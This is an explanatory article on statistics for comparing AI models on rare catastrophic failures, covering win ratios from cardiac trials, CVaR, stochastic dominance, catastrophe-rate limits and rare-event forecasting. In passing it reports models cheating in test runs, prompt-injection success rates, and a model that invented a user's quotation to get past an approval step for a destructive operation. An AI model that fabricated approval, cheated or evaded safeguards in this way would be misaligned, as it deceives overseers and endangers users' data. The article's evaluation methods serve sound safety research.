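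OpenEvidence, which ran the survey and was one of the four systems compared, came first for accuracy under both rules, but its win difference against the other systems fell from 24.7 to 9.6 percentage points under the stricter one. For ease of verification, the stricter rule reversed the order of two systems. Claude Opus 4.8 rose from −8.6 to 3.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 0.5 to −4.1, though the confidence intervals for both stricter results include zero. The stricter rule separates strong preferences from weak ones, but it doesn't identify dangerous answers. A physician might rate one answer much better because the other would harm a patient, or because the preferred answer cites better sources.

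### Comparing the gravest outcome first

In 1999, Finkelstein and Schoenfeld developed a test that compares patients on several outcomes in order of importance. It produces a P-value but no estimate of how large the benefit is, so Pocock and his co-authors added one in 2012, the win ratio. For a trial that records deaths, hospital stays and symptoms, it works like this:

1. Pair every treated patient with every untreated one.
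2. If one or both died during the time that both were in the trial, the one who lived longer wins.
3. If neither died, the one who stayed out of hospital longer wins.
4. If neither went into hospital, the one with the better symptom score wins.
5. Divide the treated patients' wins by their losses, leaving out any pairs that are still tied.

Wang, Ariti and colleagues (2011), in an early description of the method also titled *The win ratio*, matched each treated patient with an untreated one at similar risk, and compared all possible pairs only if matching was impractical. Most trials now compare all pairs.

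One trial that used the win ratio is TRILUMINATE, which tested a catheter procedure for repairing a leaking heart valve in 350 patients. Ajufo, Nayak and Mehra (2023), in *Fallacies of Using the Win Ratio in Cardiovascular Trials*, list the results of its 30,625 pairs:

| Outcome, gravest first | Wins for the procedure | Losses | Win difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or valve surgery | 2,884 | 2,644 | 0.8% |
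| Hospital stay for heart failure | 1,948 | 2,871 | −3.0% |
| Large improvement in quality of life | 6,516 | 2,128 | 14.3% |
| **All levels** | 11,348 | 7,643 | 12.1% |

The remaining 11,634 pairs were ties. The win ratio was 11,348/7,643 = 1.48, with a 95% interval from 1.06 to 2.13, so the trial succeeded on its main measure. But the first two levels alone had 4,832 wins and 5,515 losses, a ratio of 0.88. The whole advantage came from the mildest outcome, which patients reported themselves, knowing whether they had received the procedure. Ajufo and colleagues suspect a strong placebo effect, partly because the two groups covered about the same distance in a walking test.

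In a related method, desirability of outcome ranking, investigators give each patient a single rank for everything that happened to them, including benefits and harms, and then compare the ranks. *A patient-centric paradigm and tool for clinical research* describes this as using outcomes to analyse patients rather than the other way round. *Dalbavancin as an option for treatment of S. aureus bacteremia (DOTS)*, the plan for an antibiotic trial, uses such a ranking as the main measure of success.

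The result is a probability of superiority calculated from ranks. *Combination of Antistaphylococcal β-Lactam With Standard Therapy Compared to Standard Therapy Alone* applied the method to an earlier trial on bloodstream infections. A patient who received an extra antibiotic had a 54.5% chance of a worse outcome than one who didn't, with an interval from 48.9% to 60.1%.

An evaluator could rank an AI agent's runs in the same way. A run that finishes the task but leaks a password could rank below one that fails harmlessly, even if it has the higher benchmark score.

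### What happens to a catastrophe in one run of 1,000?

Pocock and colleagues wrote in *The win ratio* (2012) that the method "gives appropriate priority to the more clinically important event". This is true within a pair, where a death always overrides a hospital stay. But when the pairs are added up, a win decided by a death counts the same as a win decided by a hospital stay.

If we compare agents A and B on catastrophes first and ordinary scores second, almost every pair ties at the first level:

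| Level | A wins | B wins | Win difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 0% | 0.1% | −0.1% |
| Ordinary score | 63.8% | 36.1% | 27.6% |
| **Both levels** | 63.8% | 36.2% | 27.5% |

The win ratio is 1.76, the same to two decimal places as it would be if A never had a catastrophe. Checking for catastrophes first doesn't change the winner of any pair, because a run scored at −100,000 already lost to every ordinary run, so A's win probability stays at 0.6375.

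Ranking severe failures first does help if the score fails to record the catastrophe. Suppose A finishes a task, wipes the database afterwards, and still gets 80 points from a grader that checks only the finished task. That run would win most of its comparisons on score alone, and ranking severe failures first turns those wins into losses. But only one run in 1,000 is affected, so A's win probability can't change by more than 0.001.

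DAPA-MI, a trial of the drug dapagliflozin in 4,017 heart-attack patients, shows how this can happen. The investigators had planned to compare cardiovascular deaths and hospital stays for heart failure, but too few occurred, so they switched to a hierarchy of seven outcomes, with death at the top and weight loss at the bottom. The win ratio was 1.34, with an interval from 1.20 to 1.50.

Weight loss contributed nearly 5 percentage points to the win difference, while none of the top four levels contributed more than 0.3 in either direction. The originally planned analysis showed no effect. Pocock, who helped invent the win ratio, and his colleagues doubt that the hierarchical analysis captured a meaningful benefit.

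### The critics and their remedies

Ajufo and colleagues make the same criticism more generally. Each level of the hierarchy has the same weight, so the least important outcome can produce a significant win ratio by itself. They also object that a patient who dies one day later than another gets a full win.

Ranking outcomes strictly by severity can also give the most severe one too much influence. *Interpretational challenges of the Win Ratio in analyzing Hierarchical Composite Endpoints* (Thomsen, Gasparyan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical trial in which every untreated patient dies slightly earlier than the treated ones, but every treated patient has a severe non-fatal event. Because deaths are compared first, the treatment wins every pair and the severe events are never counted. The paper also points out that hierarchical comparisons can still form cycles and are still subject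 to Hand's paradox.

An evaluator could instead multiply the win difference at the first level by a weight before adding the difference at the second. B overtakes A once the weight exceeds 0.276/0.001 = 276, so the evaluator has to decide whether one catastrophe is worse than 276 ordinary losses, much as using the average required deciding how many points to deduct for a catastrophe. A deduction in points is easier to interpret, because an ordinary loss may be by one point or by thirty. According to Pocock and colleagues, trials rarely weight outcomes, partly because people find it hard to agree on the weights.

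Some researchers who use desirability of outcome ranking instead give partial credit, assigning a value to each rank and comparing averages. *Ceftazidime-avibactam as monotherapy or in combination for targeted treatment* (2026) does this for 123 intensive-care patients who received an antibiotic alone or with other drugs. After adjustment for differences between the groups, 29.8% died with the antibiotic alone and 20.4% with the combination.

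Comparing pairs only on survival gave the combination a win probability of 54.7%, which is 50% plus half the 9.4-point gap in death rates. The researchers then tried three sets of values for the ranks. The set that valued survival most produced the largest difference in average credit, equal to the full 9.4-point gap. None of the three differences was statistically significant. Trying several sets of values at least shows readers whether the conclusion depends on that choice.

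The simplest remedy is to publish the results for each level separately. Pocock and colleagues recommend reporting the win difference alongside the win ratio, and show how much each level contributes to the win difference. Thomsen and colleagues also want separate results, and advise against combining outcomes of vastly different severity. A slightly worse answer and a destroyed database differ that much, so their advice counts against using a single hierarchy for A and B.

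Researchers disagree about how to treat ties, which matter more when severe events are rare. Ajufo and colleagues prefer the win odds, which give each side half of the ties. For the TRILUMINATE trial, the win ratio was 1.48 and the win odds were 1.28. Pocock and colleagues consider the win odds uninformative and use the win difference to show the effect of ties. In *Win statistics applied to registry-based randomized clinical trials*, a reanalysis of five heart trials, between 75% and 92% of pairs tied. In one trial, the win ratio was 1.40 and the win odds were 1.04.

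The gap would be even wider for AI catastrophes. If A has a catastrophe in one of every 1,000 runs and B in one of every 2,000, and we compare only catastrophes, A's win ratio is 0.5 and its win odds are 0.999. Readers can tell from the win ratio that A's catastrophes are twice as common, but not that they are rare, and the win odds make the agents look almost identical. Publishing the two rates would show readers both how rare the catastrophes are and how much the agents differ.

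### When severe failures are common

Ranking the most severe outcome first works much better when that outcome is common. In PARTNER, a trial of a catheter-implanted heart valve for patients too ill for surgery, 55 of 179 patients with the valve died, compared with 89 of 179 without it. The win difference was 26.8 percentage points, and deaths accounted for 18.6 of those points.

Medical AI may be another suitable case. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compares a ranking based on clinicians' preferences with separate scores for harmlessness and accuracy. Some of the most preferred models had negative average scores on these criteria and failed them often, while some models with better safety results ranked much lower. The models didn't all answer the same cases, so these results can't establish which model is safest, but they suggest that preference votes are a poor substitute for a safety check.

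Evaluators could compare two answers on safety first, and on quality only if both were safe or both were harmful. Suppose one model gives harmful answers 20% of the time and another 5% of the time, and their failures are independent. Safety would then decide 23% of pairs, and the riskier model would have to win about 60% of the rest to win half of all pairs. If the rates were 0.2% and 0.05%, it would need to win only 50.1% of the rest.

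## Which measures describe the worst outcomes directly?

An evaluator can measure the bad end of each model's score distribution without pairing runs. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average score of a model's worst runs. Stochastic dominance compares two models' scores at every level, from their worst runs to their best. A catastrophe rate is the share of runs that end in catastrophe. CVaR and stochastic dominance show a rare catastrophe clearly only if its score is low enough, but to use a catastrophe rate, the evaluator only has to define what counts as a catastrophe.

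### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at 5% is the mean of the worst 5% of outcomes. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) credits the measure to Rockafellar and Uryasev, who published it in 2000. Some papers call CVaR "tail value at risk".

Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, give a small example. A system scores 0 in 4% of runs, 0.5 in 8% and 1 in the other 88%. Its mean is 0.92. The worst 10% of runs contain all the zeros and enough of the 0.5s to fill the remaining 6%, so CVaR at 10% is (0.04 × 0 + 0.06 × 0.5)/0.10 = 0.3. In general,

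$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha q(t)\,dt,$$

where α is the share of runs to average and q(t) is the score at the t-th quantile, so q(0.05) is the score that separates the worst 5% of runs from the rest. If α is 1, CVaR is the ordinary mean.

With normal scores, the worst 5% average 2.06 standard deviations below the mean, which gives agent B a CVaR of about 49. Agent A's worst 5% consist of the 0.1% of runs that destroy the data and 4.9% of ordinary bad runs, which average 54.3. If a disaster is worth −100,000, A's CVaR is

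$$\frac{0.001\times(-100{,}000)+0.049\times 54.3}{0.05}\approx -1{,}950.$$

| Runs averaged | B | A, disaster worth −100,000 | A, disaster worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (the mean) | 70 | −25 | 74.9 |
| Worst 5% | 49.4 | −1,947 | 53.2 |
| Worst 1% | 43.3 | −9,957 | 43.2 |
| Worst 0.1% | 36.3 | −100,000 | 0 |

At the high severity, every row favours B. If the evaluator scores the disaster 0, A looks better on the mean and on the worst 5% of runs, because one zero among fifty bad runs hardly matters. The agents are about equal on the worst 1%, and the problem becomes obvious only at a much smaller fraction, such as the worst 0.1%. An evaluator who already knew the disaster rate could choose the fraction to match it, but could also report the rate directly.

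CVaR also favors B at milder severities than the mean does. B has the higher CVaR at 5% once a disaster scores below about −190, but it has the higher mean only below −4,925. The difference arises because CVaR leaves out the other 95% of runs, where A gains most of its lead. At a severity of −1,000, someone who runs thousands of tasks and adds up the results should still choose A, and would lose almost 4 points a task by choosing B for its CVaR.

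### When CVaR repeats the mean

Bourigault and colleagues prove that CVaR adds nothing to a ranking when runs below the top score are rarer than the chosen level. The tail then contains every imperfect run plus some perfect ones, and

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac{\mu-(1-\alpha)\,x_{\max}}{\alpha},$$

where μ is the mean and $x_{\max}$ is the highest possible score. The cheating rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 are an example. Counting a run without cheating as 1, their CVaRs at 5% are 0.84 and 0.18. The difference looks far more dramatic than pass rates of 99.2% and 95.9%, but it is the same difference multiplied by 20. A model that cheated in more than 5% of runs would get a CVaR of 0, whether its rate was 6% or 60%.

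On real graded scores, CVaR may also stay close to the mean. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) tested eleven language models on 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three language models, two of them among the eleven tested, judged each answer for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliability. *SHARP* combined these judgments into a risk score on a logarithmic scale. CVaR here is the average risk on the worst 5% of prompts, so lower is better. Claude Sonnet 4.5, also one of the judges, had the lowest CVaR at 1.69, and Llama 3.1 405B had the highest at 8.40.

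According to the abstract, models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail, but the main results don't show this. Every pair of models that differs twofold in CVaR also differs at least 2.8-fold in the mean. Ranking by CVaR instead of the mean only swaps the second- and third-place models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose means are almost identical. CVaR could still be useful, because the prompts may not have produced the kind of failure that separates the two measures.

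The study shows that the choice of scale affects how clearly CVaR separates the models. With a risk score that can't exceed 1, ten of the eleven models had a CVaR between 0.96 and 1. The logarithmic scale spread the same models out.

### First-order and second-order dominance

CVaR at one level can favour A while CVaR at another favours B. Stochastic dominance requires agreement at every level. Suppose three models each have four equally likely scores, listed here from worst to best:

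| Model | Scores | Mean of the worst one, two, three and four scores |
|---|---|---|
| **X** | 50, 60, 70, 80 | 50, 55, 60, 65 |
| **Y** | 40, 60, 70, 80 | 40, 50, 56.7, 62.5 |
| **Z** | 30, 60, 80, 90 | 30, 45, 56.7, 65 |

X dominates Y in the first order, because X's score is at least as high in every position and higher in one. X doesn't dominate Z in the first order, because Z's two best scores are higher than X's. But X does dominate Z in the second order, which requires only that X's CVaR, the mean of its worst scores, is at least as high as Z's at every level from 0 to 100% and higher at some level.

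These relations settle the choice for whole groups of users without anyone having to specify a utility function. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) explains that anyone who prefers higher scores should choose a model that dominates in the first order. If the model dominates only in the second order, the same holds for anyone who is also risk-averse, meaning that extra points are worth less to them the more they already have.

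Neither A nor B has first-order stochastic dominance over the other, because A has the disasters but its ordinary runs are better. If a disaster is scored −100,000, B has second-order dominance over A, because its CVaR is higher at every level. The same is true for any score of −4,925 or lower, the point at which B's mean overtakes A's. If a disaster is scored 0, neither has second-order dominance, because A has the higher mean but B has the higher CVaR at 0.1%.

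A can't dominate B if A's worst runs are worse than anything B does, even when those runs happen only once in a billion. Dominance therefore accounts for every catastrophe that the score records, but it often gives the evaluator no ranking. In one sample analysed in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (2022), first-order dominance ranked just two pairs of classifiers and identified no clear best or worst.

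### What "almost" dominance allows

Dror, Shlomov and Reichart (2019), in *Deep Dominance*, recommended a looser condition for comparing neural networks. Their method lines up two sets of scores from worst to best, squares the gap at each position, and calculates what share of the total comes from positions where the supposedly better model is behind:

$$\varepsilon=\frac{\int_{q_A<q_B}\big(q_A(t)-q_B(t)\big)^2dt}{\int_0^1\big(q_A(t)-q_B(t)\big)^2dt}.$$

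This violation ratio is 0 if A dominates B in the first order and 1 if B dominates A. Dror and colleagues declare A better if the ratio is below 0.5 after allowing for sampling error.

They applied the method to 510 published comparisons of language-tagging networks, and it picked a winner every time. A Mann-Whitney test, which they used to check for strict dominance, was significant in only five. But the ratio for A over B and the ratio for B over A always add up to 1, so a cut-off of 0.5 nearly always produces a winner, and producing one isn't evidence that the choice is right. Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2022), whose software package *deep-significance* includes the test, found that a stricter cut-off of 0.2 gave a better balance of errors.

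If the disaster is scored 0, the ratio for agents A and B is about 0.05. A would count as almost dominant under both the 0.2 and 0.5 cut-offs, even though it destroys a database once in 1,000 runs. It would still pass the 0.2 cut-off if it destroyed a database once in 270 runs, and the 0.5 cut-off if it did so once in 90.

With the disaster scored at −100,000, the ratio is above 0.99999, far over the 0.5 cut-off, so B wins. The method squares the gaps, so it gives large losses more weight than the mean does. B wins whenever a disaster is scored below about −120.

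One of Dror and colleagues' examples shows the same effect. They compared training a network to recognise names in text with and without variational dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Dropout had the higher mean, 0.885 against 0.877, but its worst result was 0.012, compared with 0.555 without it. The test favoured training without dropout, with a ratio of 0.028. The researchers defend this choice because the collapsed results make future performance less certain. The larger number of scores with dropout, 2,599 against 225, may also have given it more chances to collapse.

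### Ranking language models by dominance

Nitsure and colleagues applied second-order dominance to twelve language models, comparing them on 5,000 instructions from the Mix-Instruct dataset. They used eight automatic metrics of how well an answer matched the expected one. To combine the metrics, they replaced each score with its percentile among all the models' scores on that metric, then took the geometric mean of the eight percentiles. They calculated a violation ratio for each pair of models and ranked each model by its average ratio against the other eleven, which avoids choosing a cut-off.

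| Model | Mean win rate | First-order dominance | Second-order dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Assistant | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ChatGLM | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Alpaca | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Vicuna | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Flan-T5 | 6 | 11 | 12 |
| StableLM | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| MPT-7B | 12 | 12 | 10 |

The same four models rank highest under every method. Flan-T5 moves the most, from sixth by mean win rate to last by second-order dominance. Nitsure and colleagues attribute this to the mean win rate counting only wins, without measuring how heavy the tail of bad outcomes is. They warn that it can overrate risky models.

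Their warning is consistent with the bound on how far a rare failure can move a win probability, but Flan-T5 is weaker evidence for the warning than it looks. First-order dominance already ranks the model 11th, so much of the drop doesn't depend on giving the tail extra weight. None of the published rankings uses the plain mean score, which might also have revealed the problem.

Another difficulty is that converting scores to percentiles before measuring the worst outcomes discards their severity. A percentile is the share of all the models' scores that a given score beats, so it is itself a win probability. If A's disaster is already the lowest score in the pool, making it a thousand times worse doesn't change its percentile. This hardly matters for instruction-following, where the metrics don't record catastrophes anyway, but it would matter in a test of agents that can delete files.

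In a second experiment, the team ranked five models by the toxicity of their answers to about 20,000 prompts. First-order and second-order dominance gave the same ranking, and MosaicML's MPT 30B was the least toxic. Among the three Llama 2 models, the larger ones were more toxic.

### Later work on dominance and tails

Several later papers compare models without first combining the metrics into one number. *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024) tests for dominance on several metrics at once. This preserves information about whether low scores on different metrics occur together, which matters because an answer that is both wrong and toxic may be worse than two answers with one fault each. *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) allows some metrics to give only an order,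 while for others the distances between scores are also meaningful. This suits safety tests that use ordered grades for severity and numerical scores for task performance.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) uses dominance in training rather than testing. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers, and safe versions usually limit the average harm, or "cost", of those answers. The paper's method instead trains the model so that its whole distribution of harm is at least as good as a reference model's. If this succeeds, harms above any given threshold, including catastrophic ones, are no more common than in the reference model. The protection is weak if the reference model itself often causes catastrophic harm.

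Two models can have the same mean and CVaR but differ in the shape of their tails, which is how quickly outcomes become rarer as they get worse. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) compared toxicity scores for 30,000 answers from each of four language models and found that tail shape didn't help to tell the models apart. The tails looked heavy at first, meaning that extreme scores were more common than in a bell curve's tail. This was an artefact of a toxicity scale that stops at 1, and it disappeared when Zhou converted the scores to log odds.

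### A catastrophe rate with a limit

The simplest alternative is to define a catastrophe, count how often it happens, and report the rate on its own line:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score of other runs | 75 | 70 |
| Runs that destroy the user's data | 1 in 1,000 | none |

These two lines contain nearly all the important information in the example. They stay the same whether the evaluator scores a catastrophe 0 or −100,000, but they depend on what the evaluator counts as a catastrophe. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) proposes comparing an agent with a baseline rather than with the best possible result, to separate harmful performance from mediocre performance. If the baseline is what would have happened without the agent, an unfinished task isn't a catastrophe, but a destroyed database may be. A single rate also treats all catastrophes alike, but the evaluator can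 instead report a separate rate for each level of severity.

A good CVaR doesn't guarantee a low catastrophe rate. *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026) compares agents that defend a simulated computer network. It calls an episode catastrophic if the average alert level is above 8, which corresponds to attackers taking over several machines in a coordinated way.

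| Agent | Mean return in the worst 10% of episodes | Catastrophic episodes |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO-GAT | −5,864 | 3.5% |
| MAPPO-GNN | −6,108 | 1.0% |
| MAPPO-MLP | −6,226 | 1.5% |
| C-MAPPO-GAT | −9,694 | 0% |

The agent with the best CVaR had the most catastrophes, and the one with the worst CVaR had none. MAPPO-GNN had one catastrophe in 100 episodes and MAPPO-MLP had three in 200, so the order of those two could easily be chance. CVaR and the catastrophe rate can disagree because the return and the alert level measure different things. If the return doesn't fully reflect a catastrophe, averaging even the very worst returns may not reveal it.

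An evaluator can go further and reject any model whose rate of catastrophic failure exceeds a set limit, however capable it is, then compare the rest by average performance. Rabanser and colleagues treat safety as a hard constraint of this kind. They suggest that organisations set minimum safety thresholds before an agent moves from a pilot to real use, with stricter requirements for agents that act without human review. They cite as a precedent the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

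Abhishek and colleagues propose a limit on CVaR instead. With a limit of 4 on their risk score, five of the eleven models would qualify. But under a CVaR limit, good results elsewhere in the tail can offset a catastrophe. If the disaster were scored 0, A would pass any limit on CVaR at 5% that B passed.

### Does a strict limit ignore benefits?

Someone who accepts the expected-utility argument will object to a fixed limit on the rate of disasters, because for any harm, some benefit could outweigh a tiny chance of it. A limit of one disaster in 2,000 runs rejects a brilliant model that has one in 1,999 and accepts a mediocre model that has one in 2,001. The limit also rejects agent A if it destroys a database once in 1,000 tasks, even if the engineers it would replace do so once in 500. In that case, rejecting A leads to more lost databases than using it would.

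A model can also meet a limit by doing very little. Abhishek and colleagues point out that a low risk score may mean a model refused or deflected a request rather than handled it safely. In the network experiment, the agent that had no catastrophes also had a lower average return.

The usual reply is that people consider the benefits when they choose the limit. A hospital, a software company and an aviation regulator can choose different limits, depending on what they stand to gain and who would be hurt. The limit then keeps them from reopening the question each time a more capable model appears, when they can easily measure the benefit but can only guess at the harm.

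The invented agents show why this can be sensible for a user who doesn't know how bad a disaster would be. Choosing B over A loses the user at most 5 points a task, which would be A's lead if its disasters did no damage. If a disaster is worth −100,000 points, choosing B gains the user 95 points a task, and more if disasters are worse than that.

The reply is weaker when rejecting an agent would lose far more than 5 points a task, as it could for a research group whose agent occasionally finds a valuable drug candidate. The group then has to estimate the harm after all, or reduce it by other means, such as keeping backups and denying the agent access to anything it could destroy. Where people already do the same work, their rate of disasters is a better starting point for the limit than zero.

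## How can models be compared on failures too rare to appear in a test?

If no run in a test ends in a catastrophe, the evaluator can't tell from the average, the win probability or the CVaR whether the model ever causes one. They can still use the number of runs to calculate an upper bound on the catastrophe rate, but the bound is often too loose to show which of two models has the lower rate. Researchers have tried to learn more from the same budget by extrapolating from small tests, or by sampling from a version of the model that fails more often.

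Agent A in the invented example destroys the user's data once in 1,000 runs. A test of 500 runs has a 61% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) of including no disaster. If a disaster is valued at −100,000, A's true mean is −25, but a test with no disaster would give a mean of about 75, with a 95% interval from 74 to 76. Another 30% of tests would include exactly one disaster and give a mean of about −125. A test of this size can't produce a mean close to the true one, because each disaster lowers the mean by 200 points.

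### The rule of three

If a model fails with probability p, independently in each run, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is one in 1,000, this chance falls to 5% after about 3,000 runs, so that many runs give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

The same equation gives an upper limit on p after a test with no failures. We look for the rate at which such a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

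$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a model has no failures in n test runs, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and it works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. After 500 clean runs, the limit is about 3/500, or one failure in 167 runs. A model at that limit would fail about 60 times in 10,000 uses.

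| True failure rate | Chance that 500 runs show no failure | Runs for a 95% chance of at least one | Chance of at least one failure in 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.7% | 300 | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 61% | 3,000 | 99.995% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 30,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 300,000 | 10% |

A user who plans 10,000 tasks and wants at most a 5% chance of any disaster needs a model with a disaster rate below about one in 195,000 tasks. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 584,000 test runs without a disaster, or about 58 for every planned task.

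The rule also assumes that the runs are independent and that the test resembles real use. Ten runs on each of 50 tasks may not count as 500 independent runs. If a model always fails on one task in 1,000 and never on the others, repeating a task adds no information, and the upper limit is 3/50, or 6%.

### Comparing two rates

Comparing two models takes many more runs than seeing a single failure. For an 80% chance of a significant difference at the usual 5% level, each model needs about

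$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)\big]}{(p_A-p_B)^2}$$

runs. For rates of one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, this is about 47,000 runs per model, which would produce about 47 failures from one and 24 from the other. By the same standard, A's 5-point lead in ordinary scores takes only 63 runs per agent to detect. If both failure rates were 1,000 times lower, the evaluator would need 47 million runs per model.

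The comparison is easier if one model never fails. Agent B has no disasters, so the difference is significant once Agent A has six. It has an 80% chance of at least six in about 7,900 runs.

Published tests of rare failures are often smaller than this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 computer-use scenarios, or 2,800 per model. With extended reasoning on for both models, two attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 (0.07%) and five against Claude Opus 5 (0.18%). Anthropic says this difference can't be distinguished from noise. If the two models were equally vulnerable, seven successes would split at least this unevenly 45% of the time. Confirming a difference of this size would take about 17,000 attempts per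 model, and more if attempts in the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together.

In a separate test with web browsers, none of 1,100 attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded when the strongest safeguards were on. If the attempts were independent, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the success rate at 0.27%. But the attacker made ten attempts in each of 110 scenarios, so if success depends mainly on the scenario, up to 2.7% of similar scenarios could be vulnerable. One attack succeeded against the previous model, Fable 5, but a difference of one success is no evidence that the newer model is safer.

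OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a larger comparison. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more severe misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. If each model attempted every task, the test would be large enough to detect a fall in the flag rate from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000, but not from one in 10,000 to one in 20,000, when we would expect only about five flags against three.

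Developers can also monitor real use, which supplies far more runs than a test. Anthropic monitored its internal traffic and found Fable 5.1 getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. In one case, a destructive operation required the user's approval, and the model invented a quotation from the user. A rate just under 0.01% would still mean almost 100 cases per million completions. Monitoring comes too late to prevent the first failures, and it counts only those it detects.

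### Forecasting from a small test

A run either contains a failure or doesn't, but the probability of failure on a given query can be above zero even if the model has never failed on it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to forecast failures that a small test doesn't produce. Their method has four steps:

1. For each test query, estimate the probability that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour.
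2. Sort the queries by this probability. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest value estimates the level that one query in 1,000 reaches, and the tenth highest estimates the level that one in 100 reaches.
3. Convert each probability p to −log(−log p), and plot the ten highest values against the logarithm of how rare they are.
4. Fit a straight line to the ten points and extend it to the number of queries expected in real use.

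The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and minima. Under fairly general conditions, the far end of a distribution approaches one of three shapes, whatever the rest of it looks like. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, for which the points in step 3 lie on a line.

Suppose the line gives a probability of 10⁻⁶ for the worst of 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ for the worst of 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and on a straight line it shrinks by a third again with every tenfold increase in queries:

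| Queries | Exponent | Probability of failure on the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 |

A developer who tried each of the first 1,000 queries once would probably see nothing wrong, but the forecast predicts a query that fails once in 60 attempts.

For their main experiments, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries asking for instructions to make each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They measured how likely Claude models from 2024 were to reply with one particular harmful sentence, or with a revealing keyword in it. This probability can be calculated from the model's probabilities for each word, even if the sentence never appears in a test. Jones and colleagues then made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries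 and checked them against much larger sets. Their method fits a line to the most extreme test queries, and for comparison they also fitted a log-normal model to all the test queries.

| Quantity forecast | Typical error, extreme value method | Typical error, log-normal model |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability for any query | factor of 50 | factor of 250 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | factor of 6 to 7 | factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
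| Chance of at least one harmful reply (from 1,000 test queries) | factor of 20 | factor of 300 |

These factors come from the average error on a logarithmic scale, so a few very bad forecasts can raise them a lot. For the highest probability, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. The extreme value method was too optimistic 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal model. In a smaller experiment, the team sampled actual replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword. The typical error was a factor of 1.5.

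This is good enough to warn a developer that a behaviour will probably appear after release, but not to rank two models whose failure rates differ by a factor of two. One of the paper's experiments comes close to such a ranking. It used the forecasts to pick which of two models would write the more effective harmful query for a fixed budget. The picks were correct 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always giving the more common answer. When the true probabilities differed by a factor of more than 100, the picks were correct 79% of the time.

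The larger sets were at most about 1,000 times the size of the tests and contained the same kinds of queries. Jones and colleagues think the method could extrapolate further, but they didn't test this or what happens when users change their behaviour.

Extrapolation also works only if the common results contain some trace of the rare ones. A curve fitted to A's ordinary scores would forecast that its worst score in 100,000 runs is about 32, because those scores contain no sign that A sometimes destroys a database. Forecasting that failure would require the probability that A issues a destructive command on each task, which is much harder to measure than the probability that it produces a fixed sentence.

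### Are estimates of tail shape reliable?

An evaluator can estimate the shape of the tail instead of assuming it. The usual method fits a curve to the scores beyond a high threshold and summarises the curve's shape with one number, the tail index. An index above zero means the tail is heavy, and one below zero means the tail stops at some limit.

Zhou, whose study of toxicity scores found that tail shape didn't help to tell four language models apart, set conditions in advance for accepting a difference between two models:

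- The two models have nearly equal means and nearly equal averages over their worst 10% of answers. Otherwise simpler measures already separate them.
- Each model has at least 500 scores beyond the threshold.
- The fitted curve passes a test of how well it matches the data.
- The index changes by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves by two percentile points.
- The two confidence intervals don't overlap, and the indices differ by more than 0.10.

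Without these conditions, the study would have produced three false findings. The first came from a pilot with 2,000 prompts, in which adding noise to a Qwen model's input appeared to raise its tail index by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. The pilot's curves passed the test of fit, but it had only 100 scores beyond the threshold. The second was the apparent heavy tails described earlier. The third was a difference between Qwen and Llama 3.1 8B. After Zhou corrected for the bounded toxicity scale, the two models still differed by 0.139 at one of five thresholds, and their confidence intervals didn't overlap, but the difference wasn't stable when the threshold moved.

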